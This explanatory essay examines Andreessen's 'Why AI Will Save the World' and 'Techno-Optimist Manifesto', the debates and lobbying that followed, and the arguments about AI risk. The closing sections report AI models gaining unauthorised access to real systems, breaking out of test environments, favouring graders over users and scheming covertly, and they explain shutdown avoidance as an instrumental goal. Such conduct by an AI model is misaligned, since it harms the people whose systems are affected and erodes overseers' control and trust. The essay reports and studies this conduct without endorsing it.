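# Marc Andreessen's 2023 essays "Why AI Will Save the World" and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

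## The two essays and how they spread on Twitter

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published two essays about technology in 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on June 6, argued that artificial intelligence will do enormous good and that the fear of it is a moral panic. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on October 16, widened the argument to technology as a whole and presented accelerating it as a duty. With both essays, Andreessen joined a quarrel already under way on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up.

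### Andreessen and his stake in AI

Andreessen first became known as a programmer when, as a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. Mosaic became the foundation of the internet company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, usually shortened to a16z (the 16 stands for the number of letters between the a and the z).

He had also written essays before. In "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011), he predicted that software companies would take over large parts of the economy, at a time when many people suspected another technology bubble. In "It's Time to Build" (April 2020), he attacked Western institutions for their failures in the pandemic. He later said New York City had provoked that essay by asking residents to donate rain ponchos for hospital staff who had run out of protective gowns. Both 2023 essays end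 their argument with the line "It's time to build."

TIME, citing the news site The Information, counted 18 AI startups that Andreessen's firm, a16z, backed in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. The firm's AI investments ran to hundreds of millions of dollars and included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the chatbot company Character.AI. TIME also described a16z as one of the main drivers of the cryptocurrency bubble that burst in 2022. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta. a16z had also put $400 million into Musk's purchase of Twitter.

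Andreessen closed the June essay by saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they could. He did not name the companies the firm had invested in. In an interview that month, he said he tries not to bring up specific companies in public because a16z is a registered investment adviser.

### Spring 2023

Public alarm about AI rose quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for two decades, thought the letter far too weak. In an article for Time,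 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing rogue data centres. On May 1 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

On May 16 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hinton and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Andreessen published the June essay a week later. It linked to press coverage of the pause letter and of Hinton's departure, and to Yudkowsky's article.

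On Twitter the argument had three camps. The existential risk camp, which included Yudkowsky, feared that advanced AI would kill humanity or permanently ruin its future. Its opponents called its members doomers. Researchers in AI ethics, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, worked on AI's current harms to people, such as bias, surveillance and misinformation. Many of them considered talk of extinction a distraction. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors criticised the pause letter within days of its release for focusing on hypothetical dangers.

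The youngest camp was effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose members wanted technology, and AI above all, developed as fast as possible. A handful of pseudonymous Twitter accounts started it in 2022, and it gained followers after Musk took over the site that October. The name is a play on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that had funded much of the research on existential risk. That movement's most famous donor, the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried, was arrested in December 2022. Effective altruists gave money to charity, but e/acc's followers held that building technology companies was already the best philanthropy and that regulators should leave those companies alone. E/acc's leading account, @BasedBeffJezos, belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. He was anonymous until Forbes identified him in December 2023.

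### Why Andreessen wrote

Andreessen gave his reasons for writing the June essay a few weeks later, when the technology analyst Ben Thompson interviewed him for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. One general reason, he said, was that the technology industry had a responsibility to explain itself, because outsiders had dismissed it as trivial for years and now condemned it as evil.

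The other reason was political. Andreessen saw an "anti-AI movement" that knew little about the technology and was hysterical, much as he thought governments and the press had been during the pandemic. He could have tolerated this as opinion, but he told Thompson that "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as well as in Brussels and other capitals, and that demands for new laws had reached the point where he "couldn't just let that continue". On another podcast, Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, he said he writes by waiting until his frustration spikes and his head is about to explode.

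Andreessen himself described the June essay as an intervention against regulation. Thompson said he was wary of having venture capitalists on his show because they tend to "talk their book", meaning they praise whatever they have invested in. Andreessen joked about bigotry against his profession and replied that Thompson's other guests talked their book too. An investor can be sincere and still have a financial interest. That interest doesn't refute any argument in the essays, but it explains why so many replies began with it.

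### What the essays say

The June essay is nearly 7,000 words long. Andreessen began by defining AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He promised that it would make "everything we care about better", with benefits including a patient tutor for every child, new medicines and faster economic growth. He then accused the people calling for regulation of being either true believers or profiteers, whom he called "Baptists" and "bootleggers" after an old theory about prohibition. He went on to discuss five risks in turn.

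In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen rejected four of the five risks he discussed. He argued that AI will not kill us all, because it is not alive and has no goals. He considered the fear that its output will ruin society a pretext for censorship. He also argued that AI will not take all the jobs, because the amount of work in an economy is not fixed (economists call the belief that it is fixed the lump of labour fallacy), and that it will not lead to crippling inequality, because its makers earn the most by selling it to everyone. He accepted the risk that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and proposed enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defence.

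He added to these a danger he called the greatest of all, that China rather than the West might come to dominate AI. He therefore argued that large companies and startups should build as fast as they can, open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, and governments should work with the private sector on defence and on beating China. The first two risks on his list were those raised by the two camps on Twitter that wanted restraint, the existential risk camp and the AI ethics camp respectively. He treated them as one movement, with AI ethics having branched off from existential risk, although their members spent much of that spring arguing with each other.

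The manifesto is shorter than the June essay, at about 5,000 words, and proceeds by assertion, with the words "We believe" appearing more than a hundred times. Only one part is about AI. The rest covers growth, free markets and energy, and includes ambitions such as a world population of 50 billion or more. Fortune (2023) treated it as a sequel that took the themes of the June essay "to new extremes". In June Andreessen had called the development of AI a moral obligation. In October he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He also listed enemies, by which he meant ideas rather than people, including "existential risk" and "tech ethics".

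The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" in place of notes or citations, and Andreessen recommends that readers study their work. Most are economists, inventors and writers, including Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek and Ada Lovelace, and one, John Galt, is a character from an Ayn Rand novel. But the list opens with three Twitter accounts, and the first two, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, belonged to the pseudonymous leaders of e/acc. Their inclusion gave two accounts whose owners were still anonymous prominent recognition from one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors. Andreessen did not name e/acc in the text, but he declared a belief in "accelerationism" and borrowed one of the movement's favourite phrases, the "techno-capital machine", from the philosopher Nick Land, who is also on the list.

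### How they circulated

Andreessen had about 1.2 million Twitter followers when the June essay came out. Fortune reported on it the same day in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman, 2023). The online magazine The Free Press ran it under the title *AI Will Save the World*. The economists' blog Marginal Revolution shared it in *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) and excerpted the passage where Andreessen concedes that AI will help criminals and terrorists.

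Andreessen then talked about the first essay for most of June, starting with a discussion on Spaces, Twitter's live audio service, with Anton Troynikov, the founder of the AI database company Chroma. The podcast Moment of Zen republished the recording on June 15 as *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), and described the people who asked questions at the end as "a select audience of entrepreneurs and builders in AI". They included Beff Jezos, whom the manifesto listed as a patron saint of techno-optimism four months later, and Amjad Masad, the head of the programming company Replit, in which a16z had invested.

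A day later a16z released its own podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which Casado, a partner at the firm, interviewed Andreessen. Andreessen also appeared with Lex Fridman, whose podcast has one of the largest audiences in technology, and by then Fortune (2023) was calling the essay "much-discussed". Few of these hosts were likely to challenge him. Casado was a colleague, as was Sriram Krishnan, one of the two hosts of Aarthi and Sriram. Thompson told his readers that he mostly agreed with Andreessen and that his attempts to push back might not satisfy everyone. But he did ask at least one hard question, about what evidence would change Andreessen's mind. Andreessen answered by asking whether today's systems were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the earth.

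The manifesto spread in much the same way. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) recorded an episode of the firm's podcast about it, based on questions listeners sent over Twitter. Tobias Lütke of the online shopping company Shopify, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the investor Steven Sinofsky all praised it. These endorsements show that the manifesto pleased technology founders, but they are weaker evidence of wider appeal, since a16z was a large investor in Coinbase and Sinofsky had long worked with the firm.

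A month later, on November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and many people on Twitter saw this as a coup by the doomers. Lichtenberg (2023), writing in Fortune that weekend, found Andreessen "typically vocal" on the site, saying in effect "I told you so" in the language of e/acc.

### Who answered, and whom he blocked

The best-known reply to the June essay from people worried about existential risk was "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had published a friendly interview with "the brilliant Marc Andreessen" in February 2023. It disputed, among other things, Andreessen's confidence that people will stay in control of the systems they build. Effective altruists, uneasy at how fast the essay was spreading, collected objections on their own forum.

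Critics closer to AI ethics objected mainly to Andreessen's sales pitch and said little about extinction. The technology newsletter Disconnect placed the June essay in a long line of "misleading futuristic visions" that the industry uses to create hype and extract profits. When the manifesto came out, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignored or belittled evidence of the social and economic harm technologies have done, and asked why an AI tutor for every child should come before clean water and food for the millions who lack them. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who posted a copy of the June essay with his own marginal notes, was among the critics who belonged to neither camp. He saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had answered the people who fear it with name-calling.

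Direct exchanges on Twitter were rarer, partly because Andreessen blocks people freely. He did so long before the dispute over AI, so a block from him is poor evidence that an argument about AI had troubled him. CNNMoney's *Being blocked by Marc Andreessen is the new cool* (2015) described a list of 201 accounts whose owners said he had blocked them. The list's keeper said that many of them had never attacked Andreessen personally, and traced his own block to a tweet about the hype over bitcoin, in which Andreessen was an investor. Another investor, Josh Felser, defended Andreessen, saying that anyone may curate their own feed. *Marc Andreessen blocks Jack Dorsey after Web3 spat with Elon Musk* (Thier, 2021) reported that Andreessen blocked Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, in December 2021 after Dorsey criticised venture capital and a16z in particular.

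The rebuttal that Patel lists among his own essays responds to the June essay. If Andreessen blocked him on Twitter over that rebuttal, then the often-told story that he blocked Patel for criticising the manifesto is wrong.

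## The argument about motives: moral panic, Baptists and bootleggers

Before discussing any particular risk in the June essay, Andreessen argued that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. He considered the fear of AI another panic. Among the people using it to demand new laws, he called the sincere ones Baptists and those who expect to profit from the laws Bootleggers. He argued that the Bootleggers usually win, citing the big banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and that regulating AI will therefore end up protecting large companies from competitors.

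Andreessen added that the Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. If so, a reader can oppose regulation without deciding how dangerous AI is. The argument combines a reason to distrust the warnings with a prediction about what regulation will do, and either part could be right without the other.

### What past panics can show

Andreessen's evidence for the pattern was the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about inventions. He wrote that many new technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern. But he complained that panic inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

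Jacobs asked in the margin of his annotated copy whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and where those people are in the archive. There are well-known examples. British factory inspectors reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, a century before Britain banned the last forms of asbestos. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and American drivers went on burning it for decades.

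A collection of false alarms doesn't show how often alarms are false. To measure that, someone would have to gather warnings before their outcomes were known and count how many came true. Andreessen offered no such count. The archive does support the weaker conclusion that widespread fear by itself is poor evidence of danger.

The alarm of 2023 also came from people who had helped to invent the technology, such as Hinton and Bengio. Andreessen acknowledged that "actual innovators" were among the worried, and he attributed this partly to vanity. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. He also advised readers to watch what such people do and ignore what they say.

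This is fair advice about executives who warn of extinction and keep building. It applies less well to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him his shares. OpenAI later let him keep them. Giving up money or a position is evidence that a person isn't warning for profit, though it doesn't make the person right about AI.

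### Yandle's theory and Andreessen's version

The terms "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" come from the economist Bruce Yandle. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) tried to explain something that had puzzled him in government. He had joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it and, more surprisingly, that some of the industries facing costly rules were afraid he would get the rules removed.

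Yandle concluded that companies often want regulation because it can protect them from competition and technological change. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they opposed drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they gained customers when legal sellers were closed. Regulators were content too, since a simple ban is easy to administer.

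Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* put more emphasis on the details of a rule. Baptists may care about the broad principle, but bootleggers want the particular provision that limits competition. Bootleggers would have no reason to support a ban on Sunday drinking, for instance, because they want to restrict other people's sales, not their own customers' consumption.

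Yandle's main example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal welcomed the requirement, as did most environmental groups, but it did not benefit miners of cleaner western coal. He listed some signs of such a coalition, including stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, grandfather clauses that exempt existing firms, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

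Andreessen moved Yandle's story from Sunday closing laws to national Prohibition in the 1920s, which makes little difference, but he also changed the ending. In the June essay, the Baptists are naive and end up wondering where their reform went wrong, whereas Yandle wrote in 1983 that both parties gain. Yandle later described environmentalists celebrating the protection of the northern spotted owl's forests while timber companies celebrated the resulting high prices.

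A rule can enrich a company and still do what its sincere supporters wanted. Licensing advanced AI might shelter OpenAI from competition and also make a disaster less likely. Whether that trade-off would be worthwhile depends on how likely the disaster is, so examining the supporters' motives is not enough to judge the rule.

Andreessen's best evidence was that large AI companies had asked for regulation. A licence of the kind Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 is a barrier to entry, and Yandle's theory gives good reason to be suspicious when the leading company in a market suggests one. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reported a longer version of the charge, which Andreessen made on an a16z podcast that July. He said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers and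 lobbyists, and that they wanted protection from open-source software as well as from startups. An a16z spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant.

His main precedent is less convincing. Andreessen argued that big banks had co-opted the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the financial crisis, and pointed out that the same banks are now much larger. But their growth alone can't show what the Act did, because some of the mergers that enlarged them, such as JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Washington Mutual, happened in 2008, two years before the Act.

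### Salaries and cults

Andreessen first defined Bootleggers as people who stand to profit from rules that protect them from competitors. He then widened the term to include anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic", and said that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers".

This is a different kind of interest from the one Yandle described. A university researcher doesn't sell AI, and a licensing law would not remove the researcher's competitors. Researchers may still be biased, since funding for research on a danger tends to follow concern about it, and it's reasonable to read them with that in mind. But if that funding made them bootleggers, cancer specialists would be bootleggers too. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave for people "paid to attack AI by their universities" and found a Stanford project that had reported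 many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Jacobs also pointed out that Andreessen makes more money the more AI succeeds.

Andreessen conceded that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and promised to consider the arguments on their merits. A few paragraphs later he questioned the believers' motives, saying that he wouldn't normally do this but that their position was extreme enough to justify it.

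In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen called AI risk a cult. He began with California's history of cults, including the Manson Family and the Peoples Temple. He then quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society after which all things will be changed, and inserted AI into it in square brackets. He also linked to a former researcher's unhappy account of life around two Bay Area organisations, one of them Yudkowsky's research institute.

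Accounts like that are evidence about how some small groups treat their members, not about AI, and they reveal little about the many worried researchers who never belonged to such a group. The definition also fits Andreessen, so the resemblance can't discredit the pessimists without discrediting him too. In the same essay he predicted that AI could help cure all diseases, take people to the stars and lead to a "material utopia", which is also a transformation after which all things will be changed.

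### The theory applied to a16z

Yandle noted that regulation and deregulation both relieve some people and burden others. A campaign against rules can therefore have Bootleggers too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who had served in several administrations, applied the theory to deregulation and found that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations.

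In the campaign against AI rules, a16z fits the role of the Bootlegger, because light regulation helps most of the startups it invests in. The Baptists would be people who sincerely believe that faster AI saves lives, including many followers of e/acc. Andreessen could easily be both. His financial interests are also mixed, because a16z had invested in OpenAI, which a licensing system might have protected.

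The firm entered politics openly in December 2023, when Horowitz announced that it would donate to "techno-optimist" candidates. By the following July it had put nearly $50 million into political committees, according to Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. Most of that went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

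The agenda in Karpf's title is *The Little Tech Agenda*, a statement of July 5, 2024, in which Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups and said their firm's political efforts were "entirely focused" on defending them. Later that month they endorsed Donald Trump for president in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), an episode of their podcast that compared the two candidates' policies on startups.

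By then a16z was also fighting SB 1047, a California bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. In a letter to Wiener dated August 2, a16z (2024) called his intentions laudable but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

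The large companies' opposition is awkward for Andreessen, who had said they wanted regulation to shut out startups. He could reply, using Yandle's point about details, that a company might welcome a licence requirement that keeps others out but still fight a bill that exposes it to lawsuits. By the same reasoning, though, opponents of a safety law can't assume big companies are behind it.

After Trump won the election, Andreessen said he had spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, helping with policy. Krishnan, his colleague at a16z, became a White House adviser on AI. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argued that the industry had gained clear influence by spending on the incoming administration, and had then turned to Congress. The Center also has a position to advance, since it campaigns for tighter limits on political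 money.

a16z turned to Congress in August 2025 with a super PAC network called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were backing the $100 million project, which would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) shows that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Each gave the same amount again in February 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) put their combined $50 million at about two-thirds of what the super PAC had raised by the end of March. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

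Brockman's involvement complicates the story of Little Tech against Big Tech. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive asked for licensing, and Andreessen warned of a cartel. Two years later Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen were funding the same campaign. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) described the campaign's aim as light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

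Anthropic fits Andreessen's theory better because it is a large developer that has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, noted that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself.

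The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. They spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, by Sledge's count, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation.

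In November, Leading the Future's money went mostly to safe seats. Its largest bet on a competitive race, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election, failed. Fairshake did little better, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, but most of its victories were in races its candidates were always likely to win, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to backing losers. If a16z hoped to buy a friendlier Congress, it got little for its money in the contests where money could have made a difference.

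### The laws that passed

Andreessen's prediction can also be compared with the two best-known state laws on advanced AI. Newsom signed California's SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that the law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models. They must write and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue below $500 million need to disclose only high-level safety details, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*.

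New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. Developers above it will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Both laws reverse the pattern Yandle told readers to look for. The 1977 scrubber rule burdened new plants and spared old ones, but these laws put the heavier duties on the companies that already dominate the market. Neither law creates the licensing system that Andreessen had most reason to fear in 2023.

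The firm still objected. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, granted that SB 53 had "some thoughtful provisions" for startups, Tech Policy Press reported. He also warned that it "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025). On New York, a16z's lawyers and policy staff argued that bills like those in California and New York risked overstepping constitutional limits on how states may regulate interstate commerce.

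There is a reasonable case for McCune's warning. A growing company will eventually cross the $500 million line, and fifty different state laws would be harder on a small legal department than on Google's. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, made this second point when Newsom signed SB 53. But it is an objection to many states regulating at once, and doesn't show that this law favours large companies.

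Anthropic's support for SB 53 is better evidence for Andreessen, as is the mild approval from OpenAI and from Meta, which called it "a positive step". But these companies accepted a law with lighter demands than SB 1047. KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. Companies can do that by weakening a rule or by turning it into a barrier against newcomers. Andreessen warned only about barriers, while his own firm helped to defeat the stricter bill.

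It's too early to know how either law will affect competition. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

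## The argument about AI itself: goals, speech, misuse and China

The June essay also makes claims about AI that can be judged regardless of who profits from them. Andreessen argued that AI can't have murderous goals, that nobody can test the fear that it might, and that "AI alignment" is a polite name for censorship. He thought the dangers worth worrying about were criminal misuse of AI and, above all, China.

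### Goals without life

Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it attributes to AI a property that things of its kind can't have. He wrote that AI is math and code that people build, own and control, and that, unlike animals, it did not evolve to fight for survival. He concluded that AI has no wants or goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

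This conclusion conflates being alive, having desires and acting to reach an outcome. A thermostat isn't alive and has no desires, but it keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the heating on and off. A chess program has no desires either, but it picks moves that lead to checkmate and can still beat a human player.

The argument for existential risk requires only that an AI can act towards an outcome. It might pursue something its makers didn't intend, and be so capable that they couldn't stop it. The venture capital firm Point Nine, which also invests in AI startups and shared Andreessen's hopes for AI tutors, gave the standard example in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* (2023). An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since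 it could make no more paperclips afterwards. Researchers call aims such as avoiding shutdown instrumental goals, because they help with almost any other goal. Andreessen's point about evolution is true, but it doesn't answer this worry, which doesn't depend on AI having an animal's instincts.

Calling AI math does not help either. Andreessen repeated the point on Twitter in March 2024, and Amodei replied to it at a conference that November. Hays (2024) quotes his reply in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*: "Isn't your brain just math?" Amodei said in the same talk that the models of the time were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk. *Aren’t AIs “just math”?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, compares the phrase to calling humans "just biochemistry".

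The newsletter Today in Tabs made a better case that AI is ordinary code. Its essay *A.I. Isn't People* pointed out that the programmer Andrej Karpathy had written a working language model in 200 lines of Python, and that commercial models differ from it only in scale and efficiency. Those lines explain how a model learns, but what a large model has learned is stored in billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and researchers can interpret only a little of it.

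In his rebuttal, Patel agreed with Andreessen that people exaggerate the dangers of misinformation and inequality, that regulation often does more harm than good, and that it would be very bad for China to overtake America in AI. But he objected to the words "controlled by people". He wrote that the claim that you will completely control any system you build is "obviously false", a line that Futurist Gerd's *Marc Andreessen’s “Why AI Will Save the World”* also quoted. His examples were the Chernobyl nuclear plant, whose builders didn't want a meltdown, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose biologists didn't want to release a pandemic.

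The Wuhan example is weak, because nobody has established that the pandemic began in the laboratory. Chernobyl is enough to show that owning a machine doesn't guarantee control of it, though a reactor has no goals and can't work around its operators. Patel then used Andreessen's own optimism to argue against him. Andreessen expected AI to advise generals and heads of government and to solve scientific problems that humans can't, and a loss of control matters more as a system becomes able to do more of this.

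A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dial of Progress* (2023), another reply to the June essay, defended Andreessen's conclusion. The commenter argued that the language models of 2023 had no incentive to learn instrumental goals, and that the systems that might learn them, which were trained by reinforcement learning with great freedom of action, were useless in practice. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023, but the argument's main premise no longer holds, because AI companies have since made reinforcement learning central to their best models and deployed them as agents.

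### What models did in 2026

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that a grader, usually another program, scores highly. The model may learn to do the task well or to get high scores from the grader, and both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier example of an agent that was trained to collect a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

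To separate the two, researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models on invented documents which stated that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another. They then counted how often each model did what each party wanted. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), uses a programming example to explain why these wishes must conflict. If a model learns only that its grader likes a certain way of writing loops, and then writes loops that way, it may have inferred that users like it too.

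The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Although OpenAI's developers had chosen every step of this training, it strengthened a tendency they didn't want. That tendency is a goal in the only sense the risk argument requires, though it is very different from a wish to kill anyone. The run also included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released o3 would behave.

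The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real.

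Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models were doing the kind of work they had been told to do, but on the wrong targets after a human mistake. The incidents therefore give little evidence that AI has hostile aims of its own, though they are good evidence against the claim that AI is "controlled by people" in practice. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth case at first, and that a wider search of 481 million found no more. The company has given METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

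A misconfiguration can't explain every incident that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

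### Can anyone test the claim?

Andreessen also called the fear of AI unscientific. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know when AI was entering a danger zone. This was a fair complaint in June 2023. The pause letter, for example, called for a pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 but didn't name a measurement that would show such a model to be dangerous.

No experiment can directly test the claim that AI could cause human extinction, but that claim depends on smaller ones that could turn out to be false. One is that training can give a model aims its developers didn't intend. This would lose support if models became more capable and still consistently followed their developers' intentions in tests like Højmark's. The extinction claim also depends on a model being able to hide such aims and do serious damage without human help, and on safeguards failing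 to stop it. Developers can look for each of these in their current models.

They now do so regularly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI and Apollo Research found behaviour consistent with scheming in leading models from several developers. Extra training cut the rate at which o3 took covert actions in these tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The models also became more aware that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

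This problem affects most of the evidence. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic advised caution about the failure rates from its audits, because the auditors had deliberately searched for scenarios in which models misbehave. A high rate may therefore exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. It is also possible that a model has a low rate only because it recognised the test. Nobody has found a way to check whether results from today's models will hold for models much more capable than the people testing them.

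Andreessen's position is a prediction too. He wrote that AI will never develop a mind of its own, and he named no finding that would change his view. When Thompson asked him for such a finding in the Stratechery interview, Andreessen only joked about AI systems seizing control of their computers. The escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment comes fairly close to what he described.

### What "alignment" means

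Andreessen answered the fear that AI will damage society mostly by discussing vocabulary. He wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone had called their subject "AI safety". The term had recently changed to "AI alignment", which he attributed to people worried about hate speech and misinformation. He saw this as the same campaign for censorship he had watched up close in social media.

This history is wrong about where the word "alignment" came from. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that the objectives of a very capable machine might not be perfectly aligned with human values. That year Yudkowsky's institute published a research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Andreessen's own passage on alignment links to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

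Andreessen was right that the word "alignment" had taken on a broader meaning. AI companies used similar training to make chatbots follow instructions and to make them refuse offensive requests, and they called both alignment. As he accurately reported, some people in the existential risk camp disliked this enough to propose the name "AI notkilleveryoneism". But the older meaning was still in use, even at his own firm. *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), a page for an a16z podcast, uses "organic alignment" to mean teaching AI to care about people and warns that treating advanced AI as a mere tool could be catastrophic.

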